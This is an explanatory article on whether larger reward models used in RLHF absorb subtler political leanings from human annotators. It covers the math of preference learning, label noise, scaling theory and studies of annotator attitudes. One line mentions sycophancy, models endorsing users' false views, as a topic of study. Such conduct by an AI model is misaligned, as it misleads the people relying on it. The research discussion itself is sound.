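# Do larger reward models pick up subtler annotator ideology?

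## How a reward model learns from people's choices

A reward model is a language model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score for how much people would like that response. Developers of AI chatbots pay people, called annotators, to compare pairs of responses, then train the reward model to predict their choices. They use its scores to help train a second language model, the policy model, which writes the answers that users read. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

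Annotators have political and social views, and those views sometimes affect which response they pick. A reward model trained on their picks may develop a slant, meaning a measurable tendency to score one side's statements or values higher, whatever the cause. Larger language models tend to pick up fainter regularities in text than smaller ones do. Does a larger reward model also pick up fainter traces of its annotators' views? If so, are the extra patterns it learns real information about people, noise, or values that nobody meant to teach?

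The answer matters because a slant in the reward model passes to the policy models trained on it. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with deliberately biased labels. The researchers took choices between job recommendations, flipped a growing share of them towards gender stereotypes, and trained ordinary reward models on the result. Each reward model then selected the responses used to train a policy model. The more biased the labels were, the more often the policy model recommended the stereotyped job. The bias also carried over to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. In a separate experiment, the researchers built a reward from many separately weighted criteria, then raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument. Three policy models trained with this reward moved to the right,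 including on political topics left out of training. The researchers introduced the slant themselves in both experiments, so the results show that policy models can pick up a slant from the reward, but not how often real annotators' ideology introduces one.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many teams new to the field skip human data and use AI feedback or an off-the-shelf reward model. A slant in a published reward model can therefore affect projects that hired no annotators.

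### From a choice to a score

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it, usually both written by a language model, and picks one response. This choice is recorded as a preference label. In some interfaces, annotators also rate how strong their preference is, for instance on an eight-step scale from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other. Developers often reduce these ratings to a binary choice before training, which removes the difference between weak and strong preferences from the data.

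An early and unusually well-documented example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers hired about 40 contractors and collected their rankings of responses to some 33,000 prompts. To save time, they showed a contractor four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers considered that high for such a complex task, but two people would still choose differently in more than a quarter of comparisons.

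A reward model starts as an ordinary language model, called the base model, which has already learned facts and associations from its training text. The last layer of a language model normally converts its internal state into a probability for every possible next word. Developers replace that layer with a much smaller one that converts the internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Before training on preferences, the model already has a rich representation of what the response contains, but it has not yet learned how to turn that representation into a score.

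The rule comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score of response *y* to prompt *x*. The probability that an annotator prefers the first response to the second is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

where σ, the sigmoid, is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Suppose one response scores 2.3 and the other 1.3. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the first response wins 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives even odds and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, since only the gap enters the formula. A single score means nothing by itself.

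Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the penalty, or loss, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

With the gap of 1 above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked the response with the higher score and 1.31 if the annotator picked the other. If 100 annotators judge the same pair and 73 choose the first response, the average loss is lowest when the gap is almost exactly 1. The model therefore minimizes its loss on that pair by reproducing the pooled preference, meaning the share of all annotators who prefer one response to the other. If 5 of the 73 chose the first response for political reasons, the gap reflects those reasons along with everyone else's.

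Developers use a reward model's scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the policy model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training pushes the policy model towards high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, argues that any two reward models with the same preference rankings will yield the same trained model. This is true for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, but it doesn't always hold for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, where a larger gap between scores gives a stronger push. If a faint slant in the reward model adds 0.1 to the score of one of two otherwise equal responses, best-of-N will always pick that response over the other, while reinforcement learning will push the policy model only slightly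 towards it.

Reward models vary widely in size. Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters, even for a policy model with 175 billion, because it saved computing power and because training at the larger size could be unstable. More recently, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Researchers generally use parameter count as a proxy for capacity, meaning how complex a pattern a model can represent. The proxy is rough because a larger reward model nearly always starts from a larger base model, which has also learned more from its text. A comparison between sizes therefore varies both capacity and how much the base model has learned.

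### Choices without choosers

The formula doesn't refer to the annotator, and the data usually doesn't either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, list what an outside analyst typically finds in a preference dataset: the prompts, the candidate responses, the label, often a timestamp, and only sometimes an identifier for the annotator. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for the missing information, which affects the label but is never given to the reward model as input. A reward model therefore can't learn that some annotator is a committed libertarian and discount that annotator's picks on tax policy. It gives each response a single score, so any view that shifts enough labels in the same direction becomes part of what looks like the response's quality.

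Outsiders usually know little about who the annotators were. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that the major public preference datasets either had a single annotator per comparison or merged several annotators' choices into one consensus label. They also cite an analysis which found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were after 2022. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Google's first Gemini report mentions considering diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", without making clear whether these included preference labels. The list does not include political views. The Community Alignment dataset is an exception to this lack of reporting. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that it had 3,603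 annotators in five countries, who were instructed to judge by their own opinion.

Preference labeling often comes with an external rubric, which leaves less room for annotators' personal views. How much less seems to be unknown, and the RLHF textbook lists it as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their "innate values". The remaining influence comes from annotator ideology, meaning political, moral or group-linked views that shift an annotator's choices in a consistent direction. For example, an annotator given pairs of equally accurate answers about rent control might keep picking the one more sympathetic to tenants. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a non-political example, in which they imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. When asked which answers are helpful, most of these users pass over information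 about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, because it doesn't apply to them, even though they don't object to the program. The chatbot then learns to mention the grant less to everyone.

A reward model's slant depends on the overall lean of its annotator pool, so individual annotators can have an ideology without the model acquiring a slant. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that balanced outputs don't require balanced evaluators, since people with clear and opposing stances can offset each other.

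Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested the predictions on the group left out. Accuracy was 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the others. So most of what the models learned also applied to people whose choices they hadn't been trained on, and 2.8 points of accuracy were specific to the training group. Some of that difference could come from ideology, but it could equally come from taste in length or formatting. A view that all the contractors shared would not affect the difference, because it would help predict the left-out group's choices too.

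### What "subtler" can mean

People who ask whether larger models learn subtler things may have quite different things in mind.

One way ideology can be subtle is by having only a small effect on annotators' choices. Suppose annotators choose the more left-leaning of two otherwise equal responses 52% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is a score gap of 0.08, which a factual error or a clumsy opening sentence could easily outweigh. Detecting a gap this small takes many labels, whatever the size of the reward model.

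Ideology can also be subtle because it appears only on a rare topic. Annotators might feel strongly about gun control and choose the response that fits their view nine times in ten, while almost no prompts mention it. If one prompt in a thousand did, a dataset the size of InstructGPT's would contain 33 of them. A model does well here if it can connect those few examples to related ones, which is easier if its base model already represents gun control as a partisan issue.

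Other effects are visible only in combinations of features. For example, annotators might have no general objection to a blunt tone and no general preference between parties, but mark a response down when it is blunt about their own party. If the pool of annotators leans one way, tone and party predict the label only in combination. A model that adds up the contributions of separate features will miss this however many labels it gets. Capacity in the strict sense is most relevant to this kind of subtlety.

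### Three places a slant can come from

Suppose a large reward model scores progressive statements higher than conservative ones. The annotators are the obvious possible cause, but there are two others.

The base model also influences which values a reward model favors. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models built on different base models favor different values even when the preference data are identical, a difference the labels can't explain.

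Chance is the other. *Reward model* suggests a single definite object, but a second training run on the same data gives a somewhat different one. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten reward models trained under identical conditions, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20. On chat prompts, the gap between the better and the worse response varied across the ten with an average variance of 2.37, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 1.5. On reasoning prompts, where answers are right or wrong, the variance was only 0.09. Political questions presumably resemble chat more than arithmetic in this respect. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) adds that reward models disagree most when even their base models come from separate pretraining runs: two such reward models, each asked to choose the best of 16 responses, chose differently more than half the time at every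 model size tested. (This blurs the line between chance and the base model a little. An accident of pretraining is chance to the developer who causes it and a fixed property of the base model to everyone downstream.)

Accidental slants also enter through the labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. If such answers are random, they are label noise, meaning variation that no stable feature of the prompt, the responses or the annotator pool explains, and they average out as labels accumulate. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Kopteva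 and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions may also shift many annotators' judgments the same way for long periods, in which case averaging would preserve the shift. They have not yet tested this hypothesis. If they are right, some slants come from annotators but don't reflect their beliefs.

How a slant changes as reward models get larger should depend on its source. If the slant comes from annotator ideology, it should reverse when the annotators are replaced by a pool with opposite views. A larger model should reproduce the pool's weaker and more conditional leanings more faithfully, but this improvement should level off once the model matches the pooled preference, because the labels contain nothing further to learn. If the slant comes from the base model, it should be present before any training on preference labels and should at least partly survive a change of annotators.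 It could grow or shrink with model size, depending on what the larger base model learned from its text, and knowing the annotators' views would not help predict which. If the slant comes from chance patterns, it might well grow in any one model, because a larger model can fit more of the accidents in a set of labels, particularly a small set. But its direction should vary between training runs and samples of labels, and the average over many should be near zero. Developers usually train on the preference data for only one pass to avoid overfitting, which limits how much of these chance patterns a model can memorize.

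A simple upward trend, with bigger reward models showing more slant, fits all of these explanations. Telling them apart requires changing one thing at a time. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) does this for language models more broadly. It mixed training data associated with the two main US parties in eleven proportions, repeated the training on three base models, and ran everything with three random seeds. Few studies of reward models vary all three factors as well as model size.

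The available evidence is therefore piecemeal. Some of it is mathematical, some comes from comparing annotators with different backgrounds, and some from training or auditing reward models of several sizes. Other researchers have traced values back to the base model, looked for political information in reward models' internal activations, or studied how sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's views even when they are factually wrong, changes with scale.

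## What theory predicts about model size and weak patterns

A reward model's input doesn't identify who made each choice, so the model can learn only the pooled preference between two responses. Suppose two answers to a question about rent control are equally accurate and one leans left. Annotators in group A prefer the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, and annotators in group B prefer it 30% of the time. If group A supplies 60% of the labels, the pooled preference for the left-leaning answer is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

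Training turns that share into a score gap. Write *p* for the pooled preference and *g* for the gap between the two scores. The average loss on the pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(g)-(1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)$$

The slope of this expression in *g* is σ(*g*) − *p*, so the loss is lowest where σ(*g*) = *p*, or *g* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For a pooled preference of 54%, the gap is 0.16. Either group alone would give a gap of 0.85, in opposite directions. Mixing them 60/40 leaves about a fifth of that, so a weak pattern in the labels can come from annotators whose own preferences are much stronger.

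With a 55/45 pool, the shared preference drops to 52% and the gap to 0.08. With an even pool, the preference is 50% and the gap is zero, so a reward model of any size has nothing to learn, and scoring one answer higher only raises its loss. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines a population's preference in the same way, as the average of its members' probabilities. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that fitting the "average" preference treats variation among people as noise when it is signal.

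Other pools of annotators would also give 54%. Every annotator might be nearly indifferent and pick the left-leaning answer 54% of the time, or 54% of them might always pick it and the rest never. With one label per pair and no annotator identifiers, the data look the same. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices aren't enough to identify hidden types of annotator, which requires rankings of three or more responses. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that an interface that forces a choice hides indifference, so a split vote can reflect lasting differences between people, ties that annotators had to break, or both. More parameters don't help, because the dataset doesn't contain the information needed to tell these cases apart.

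### How many labels a weak preference needs

A training set contains only a sample of choices, so the share of labels favoring the left-leaning answer can differ by chance from the true share, *p*. With *m* independent labels, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*), or about 0.5/√*m* when the split is nearly even. A true share of 54% is therefore two standard errors above 50% with 625 labels, while a true share of 52% requires 2,500. Even when the true share is 54%, about half of all samples of 625 would show a smaller share and miss the two-standard-error threshold. Detecting the 54% lean four times out of five takes around 1,250 labels.

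These totals count only relevant pairs, where one answer leans further left and no other difference decides the annotator's choice. If one pair in a hundred qualifies, a 54% lean needs a dataset of 62,500 pairs. A strong view on a rare topic is much easier to learn than a weak one. If annotators pick one side nine times in ten, fewer than ten relevant pairs will usually show it.

The same inverse-square rule appears in formal models of learning. In *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026) studied an artificial task with many hidden features of decreasing strength. They proved that to detect a feature, their algorithm needs a sample proportional to the inverse square of the feature's strength, so strong features emerge first. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026)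 derived a guarantee for Bradley–Terry training that weakens with the inverse square of the true score gap. They also trained small networks on two sets of artificial scores that ranked 16 items identically, one of which spaced the items evenly so that no two were very close. Networks trained on the evenly spaced set ranked the items more accurately, mostly when comparisons were few, and the advantage was largest on the closest pairs.

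In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show that, in their model, *M* comparisons can improve a policy model's true reward by at most an amount that grows like the square root of log *M*, however a developer uses the labels. They also trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on choices made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the predicted curve fitted well at all three sizes. However, their proof assumes that the quality of each response is an independent random draw, so knowing about one response doesn't help predict the quality of another.

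A larger reward model might get more out of the same labels through carry-over between topics. If its base model represents a leftward lean as one feature shared by answers on rent control, gun control and school funding, labels on all these topics count towards the same 625. If the base model represents each topic's politics separately, each topic needs its own 625 labels. It seems plausible that larger base models have more of these shared features, but this doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

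Carry-over also depends on which comparisons the data contain. Pukdee and colleagues fitted reward scores on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and tested the four resulting reward models on general instruction-following. The two safety-focused datasets gave 74% and 75% accuracy, compared with 82% for the dataset that matched the test. They attribute part of the difference to how well the training comparisons cover the kind of comparison in the test. A reward model trained on few political pairs has a similar gap in coverage when an auditor uses it to score political statements.

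### What a larger model can separate

So far the reward model has treated all relevant pairs alike. Now suppose the pool is even overall but uneven by topic. Group A supplies 80% of the labels on housing and 20% on immigration, perhaps because contractors with different workforces handled the two batches. The pooled preference for the left-leaning answer is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% on housing and 38% on immigration.

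A model that can't distinguish the topics averages them to 50% and learns nothing. If it can distinguish them, it learns a gap of +0.49 on housing and −0.49 on immigration, which lowers its average loss on these pairs from 0.693 to 0.664. It doesn't need many labels to do this, because with about 70 per topic, 62% is already two standard errors from an even split. An audit that averaged over both topics would find no slant in either model.

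The more capable model predicts new labels better, as long as the same contractors keep the same batches, but it has learned a combination of views that no annotator in the example holds. Group A leans left on both topics and group B leans right on both, while the reward model leans left on one and right on the other because of a staffing decision. Developers could easily train values like these into a model without anyone intending to.

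*MiCRo* (2025) generalizes this setup by giving each subgroup of annotators its own reward function and letting the mix of subgroups depend on the prompt. Any modern language model can distinguish a prompt about housing from one about immigration, so model size is more likely to matter when the relevant context is harder to recognize, such as whether a joke mocks a politician or the politician's supporters.

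Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyze the same kind of averaging among responses to a single prompt. Their question is whether a reward model should use a richer representation of responses, and their answer divides its avoidable loss into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^{*}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

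Here *L*\* is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows every pooled preference, *p̄* is the true pooled preference for a pair, and *p̃* is the average of *p̄* over all the pairs that the representation φ treats as identical. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far one probability is from another. The embedding loss is the extra loss from treating distinct responses as identical, and it falls or stays the same as the representation gets finer. The agreement cost arises because pooled preferences can contradict each other in ways that no single score can express.

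Three equal groups of annotators are enough to produce such a contradiction. Suppose they rank three answers X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Two thirds of annotators then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. To match each majority, a reward model would need to score the preferred answer higher by log 2, or about 0.69. But the score differences around this loop must add up to zero, so the best the model can do is give all three answers the same score, whether or not it can tell them apart.

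Dong and colleagues tested the division on synthetic data and on human preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies. As they gave the representation more dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. With unlimited data and an unconstrained, perfect fit, the total shouldn't rise, because a finer representation can always reproduce the scores that a coarser one allows. The rise presumably comes from how the scores were fitted or limited. The experiments varied the number of dimensions taken from fixed text encoders, which is only loosely related to the size of a language model.

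### Hidden context and the Borda count

Pukdee and colleagues show that when pooled preferences don't fit a single score, training finds the set of scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the pooled ones, weighting each pair by how often it occurs. In a synthetic test with preferences that no score could match, the average error in predicted probabilities was still 6.6 percentage points after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 points when a perfect score existed.

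Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this compromise leads the learned scores to rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average chance of beating the others. The proof covers cases where hidden context, such as the annotator's identity, affects the labels, and it assumes that every pair of responses is equally common and that data are unlimited. It lets the score be any function, so it describes a reward model with unlimited capacity, and adding parameters does not avoid the result.

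The Borda count can rank one answer above another that most annotators prefer. Suppose 60% of annotators rank a left-wing answer first, a centrist one second and a right-wing one third, while 40% rank them centrist, right-wing, left-wing. The left-wing answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The centrist answer beats the left-wing one only 40% of the time but always beats the right-wing one, so its average is higher, at 70%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these numbers scores the centrist answer about 0.3 above the left-wing one and predicts that it wins 58% of their direct contests, when it actually wins 40%. If the developer removes the right-wing answer from the comparisons, the left-wing answer ranks first, so the reward model's slant changes even though the annotators and the model's size stay the same.

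Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also rewards exaggeration. In the same example, the 60% group could pretend to dislike the centrist answer most. That answer's average would drop from 70% to 40%, and the left-wing answer would rank first. This gives annotators with strong political views a reason to misreport their second choices, though they may not do so.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context on real labels. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some annotators judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was more harmless, but a reward model's input doesn't show which instruction applied. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, a reward model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness labels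 and 25.1% for one trained on both.

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. In a test of this method, the visible text explained 0.53 of the variation in scores when helpfulness and harmlessness labels were mixed, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone. A developer could use this measure to look for political camps among unidentified annotators, although careless or inconsistent labeling would also lower it.

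### Which patterns a model learns first

The best theoretical case that larger reward models learn subtler ideology comes from work on the order in which models learn. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supposes that knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, and that a network learns the most frequently useful pieces first. If each piece takes up *C* parameters, a model with *N* parameters has room for about *N*/*C* of them. The amount of training data sets a separate limit, because a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn each piece.

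"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tests its theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. Wider networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and each subtask went from unsolved to solved at a particular scale. With the frequencies used, the paper's formulas imply that ten times the parameters lets a network learn ten times as many subtasks, while ten times the data lets it learn about five times as many. If the tighter of these two limits determines how much a model learns, a reward model won't learn a political view that appears in too few labels, however large the model is.

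In Pythia, a family of real language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, predictions of most words improved gradually over several sizes, which suggests that each prediction relies on many pieces at once. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model accurately predicts the effect of parameter count but usually underestimates the effect of longer training.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simple network keeps the features with the highest utility, defined as how common a task is multiplied by how much the feature contributes to it. For a reward model, the natural counterpart of utility is how much learning a pattern lowers the loss. If a pattern predicts the preferred answer in a share *p* of the relevant pairs, and *p* is close to ½, learning it lowers the loss by about 2(*p* − ½)² per relevant pair.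 For a 54% ideological lean, that is 0.0032 per relevant pair, or an average of 0.000032 over the dataset if one pair in a hundred is relevant. By comparison, if the longer answer is preferred in 60% of all pairs, learning that pattern lowers the loss by 0.02, over 600 times as much. A small model may well run out of capacity before learning an ideological lean this weak and rare.

Could more labels make up for a smaller model? Huang and colleagues argue that they can't entirely. They start from the usual formula for how a language model's loss depends on parameters *N* and data *D*:

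$$L(N,D)=L_0+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Unlimited data removes the last term, but the middle one remains, so there is some part of the data that a small model never learns. (The formula works the other way as well. With a fixed set of labels, *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> remains however large the model is.)

One proposed explanation for why larger networks learn rare patterns better is interference. A small network learns something from a rare example, but updates from common tasks overwrite it before the next rare example arrives. A large network has already fitted the common tasks, so those updates are weak and what it learns from rare examples can build up.

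To check this on language models, Huang and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted two invented tasks at controlled rates. Only the larger models learned the rarest versions that any model learned, and they also solved examples they hadn't seen. Models learned less well when the same number of examples came in bunches with longer gaps between the bunches, as the explanation predicts. Updates from ordinary text often happened to point along the direction that mattered for the inserted task in the 20-million-parameter model, but were almost unrelated to it in the 1-billion-parameter model.

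Even a network of unlimited width can't learn some patterns until it has enough data. Kernel regression, which predicts from similarity to past examples, approximates very wide neural networks. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020) ranks the patterns that make up the target by their prominence in the similarity measure, and finds that the less prominent ones can be learned only from a large enough sample. According to *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020), a pattern stays unlearned while the number of examples multiplied by its prominence is below a threshold.

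All of this work concerns networks that learn from scratch or from ordinary text, whereas a reward model starts from a base model already trained on a great deal of political text. That base model may already represent partisanship prominently, in which case a few hundred preference labels could be enough to teach the reward model to score responses by it. A larger reward model's advantage may therefore come mostly from what its base model learned earlier, and only a little from its greater capacity to fit preference labels.

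### When extra capacity fits accidents

A model with enough capacity to learn rare views can also learn mistakes. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that the two are hard to separate. By his definition, a model has memorized an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the example but probably wouldn't after training on everything else. Many datasets have a long tail of categories that appear only once. A learner can't distinguish a lone example of a category that will come up again from an outlier that won't. Ignoring all of these examples increases error, so a learner has to memorize the outliers as well to reach near-optimal accuracy. In one of Feldman's calculations, with 50,000 examples, about 17% appear once and failing to fit them adds around 7 percentage points of error. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*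 (2025) adds that memorized rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them.

The argument is weaker for political preference labels. In Feldman's analysis, the accuracy lost by not memorizing a label is proportional to the probability that the label is right minus the probability that it is wrong. If the annotator pool prefers one answer 54% of the time, a single label has a 54% chance of matching the majority's choice and a 46% chance of not matching it, a margin of only 8 points. Feldman also notes that when a topic has many labels, memorizing a wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm.

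Random label errors seem to reduce a reward model's accuracy only a little. Flipping 30% of labels at random moves a 54% preference to 51.6%. The same answer is still favored, but detecting the smaller gap takes about 3,900 relevant pairs instead of 625. Similarly, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that with 30% of labels flipped, reward models of different sizes kept most of their accuracy but became less confident. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested more label noise on an 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained with five passes over the data. With half the labels replaced by random ones, the model scored 0.757 and 0.629 on two benchmarks. With all of them random, it scored 0.532 and 0.452, about the same as guessing. Such benchmarks wouldn't reveal an accidental political slant, however, because a model that can't predict preferences may still happen to score one party's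 statements higher.

Real labeling errors aren't spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that disagreement concentrates on complex or ambiguous prompts and warns that reward models tend to memorize erroneous patterns. Political questions are probably among the ambiguous ones.

The usual single training pass limits such memorization because the model trains on each pair only once, so learning a quirk of one label helps with later pairs only if the quirk recurs. On a second pass, the model can lower its loss by recalling the labels. *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's language model, describes reward models whose performance collapsed on a second pass, which the developers attribute to memorization. They made one pass over about 4 million lower-quality examples and then trained on 350,000 better ones.

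Training for a single pass over the data probably doesn't eliminate the effect of model size. If larger models retain more from each rare example, as Huang and colleagues found, they should also retain more from accidental labels. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that greater capacity speeds up memorization of wrong labels, but the networks it tested saw the same arithmetic problems repeatedly.

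Larger models can also rely more on a correlation that holds in the training data but isn't what they are meant to learn. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained image classifiers of different widths to recognize blond hair in photographs where most blond people were women. On the group with the most errors, the narrowest network was wrong 25.6% of the time and the widest ones over 60%, even though the wide ones were better on average. The wide networks could rely on gender and memorize the exceptions, while the narrowest had to learn to recognize hair color because it couldn't memorize them.

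A reward model could go wrong in the same way. If annotators judge only the sources, but the better-sourced answer in most training pairs also leans left, a model that rewards left-leaning answers will predict most of their choices. It would then have a political slant that didn't come from the annotators' ideology.

It is doubtful, though, that such a slant would grow with model size. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger networks did worse on the worst group when rare groups were given extra weight and training continued until the larger networks made no errors on the training data. Without the extra weighting, networks of every size did badly on that group. Reward-model training normally uses no such weighting and stops long before the model fits every label, so reward models of all sizes are more likely to rely on the shortcut. This would also be hard to notice. *Spurious Correlations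 in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions on data from the same source, so a developer who checks accuracy on held-out pairs may see nothing wrong.

### What to look for across model sizes

The theory makes some more specific predictions about reward models of different sizes trained on the same labels and tested on political answers that match in accuracy, length and sourcing:

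- Slant learned from the pool's real leanings should level off at a score gap of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If 54% of annotators prefer one side and a single score can fit the comparisons, a gap far above 0.16 has some other cause. With too few relevant labels, models of every size should miss the lean.
- Slant that comes from noise should grow with repeated passes over the labels, probably faster in larger models.
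- Slant that comes from staffing or a shortcut should recur in every random sample of the labels, which makes it easy to mistake for ideology. It should disappear when the developer assigns annotators to topics at random, or balances the training pairs so that sourcing no longer goes with political lean.
- Values from the base model should be most visible when preference labels are few. An evenly divided pool on every topic gives the cleanest test, since its labels push the gap on matched answers towards zero and any slant that keeps reappearing must have another source.

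## How annotator identity affects labels and the models trained on them

These predictions assume that annotators' politics affect their choices enough to leave a pattern in the labels. There is good evidence that this sometimes happens, but the size of the effect depends on the material. The largest recorded effects come from posts that researchers picked because people were likely to disagree about them.

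### Political leaning and ratings of toxic language

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 US crowdworkers to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black speakers), and five contained swear words but no slurs. The workers also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including traditionalism, support for free speech even when it offends, and racist beliefs.

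Conservative annotators rated the anti-Black posts as less racist and less offensive than liberal annotators did. Conservatism had a correlation of −0.44 with an annotator's average racism rating and −0.37 with their average offensiveness rating. Squaring these correlations shows that political leaning accounts for 19% of the variation between annotators in racism ratings and 14% in offensiveness ratings. Racist beliefs account for more, at 33% and 26%. Political leaning seems to be a rough stand-in for more specific attitudes, so a dataset that records only party or ideology will probably understate how much annotators' views affect their ratings.

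On the other posts, the association was weaker and in the opposite direction. Conservative annotators found the swearing more offensive, with a correlation of 0.17, which explains 3% of the variation. They also rated the posts in African American English as slightly more racist, but the correlation of 0.08 just missed statistical significance.

An annotator who rates every response one point more harshly than others do still prefers the same responses, so a group that is uniformly stricter doesn't change the preference labels used to train a reward model. A group that is more lenient about prejudice but stricter about swearing does change them when one response in a pair is prejudiced and the other contains swearing. The reward model can learn this pattern without any information about the annotators, because both prejudice and swearing are visible in the text.

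Sap and colleagues also ran a second study that was closer to ordinary annotation work. They had 173 people rate 571 posts from existing toxicity datasets. Two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. This time, political leaning did not significantly predict ratings of anti-Black posts. Annotators' racist beliefs still did, but weakly. Conservative annotators again rated posts in African American English as more racist, and also as more offensive. The result for anti-Black posts may have changed because those posts could now also contain swearing and slurs. If conservative annotators are more lenient about the prejudice but stricter about the language, the two tendencies partly cancel out in the same post.

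Sap and colleagues also checked whether a trained model reflected annotators' attitudes by comparing their raters with Perspective API, a widely used commercial system that scores text for toxicity. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.056), and they describe this analysis as a pilot. Both correlations are low, so the system didn't reproduce either group's judgments closely. The comparison also doesn't show what caused the resemblance, since a model can miss veiled prejudice just by relying on obvious keywords.

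### Datasets that record who disagrees

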